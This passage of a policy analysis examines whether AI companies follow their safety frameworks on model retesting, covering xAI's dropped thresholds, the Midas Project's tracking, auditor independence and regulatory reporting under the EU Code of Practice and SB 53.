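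xAI provides an example of what a rater can miss by reading only the current document. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and that xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework in August. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but anyone who scored the August framework alone would not know that a model had already passed a limit the company had once proposed.

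The Midas Project comes closest to checking whether companies keep their promises. It runs a dashboard that tracks changes to safety policies and violations of them. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a consistent pattern in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. However, the group looks for failures and can find only those that leave a public trace. Without a count of the commitments companies kept, its cases can't show how often companies break them.

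#### What audits could add

Auditors could fill many of these gaps by comparing the dates in a company's testing records with the dates in its framework, and by reading the minutes of the meeting that followed a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of this kind, covering safety and security.

The companies' 2025 frameworks offered only a partial basis for outside checks on whether they test their models on schedule. Stelling and colleagues give G42 90% for involving external auditors, Anthropic and OpenAI 75%, Amazon 50%, and the other eight companies 25% or less. Some of the promised audits cover only security, so the auditors might never check when the company tests its models. All twelve companies also score 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. An auditor who discovered a missed test could therefore be unable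 to tell anyone, particularly after signing a non-disclosure agreement.

Auditors also need to be independent of the company that hires them. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute began asking companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. Raters could use the answers to give more credit for retests by organisations that don't depend on the company for income.

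Even a perfect audit would not show whether retesting had made anyone safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice "remains limited". Records of what companies found when they retested, and what they did about it, would provide some of the missing evidence.

#### What legal reporting could add

Regulators can collect dates without relying on companies to volunteer them. The AI Office could publish how many of the six-monthly updates under the EU's Code of Practice were due, how many arrived on time and how often developers relied on an exception, without revealing the contents of any test. California could publish similar figures for the regular risk reports it receives under SB 53.

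A report can arrive on time and still contain old results, so regulators would also need the date of each test, the model version and the safeguards in place at the time. If they also asked what the company decided before and after each test, they could begin to see whether reassessment affects decisions. The AI Office could use its existing powers to check a sample of the answers.
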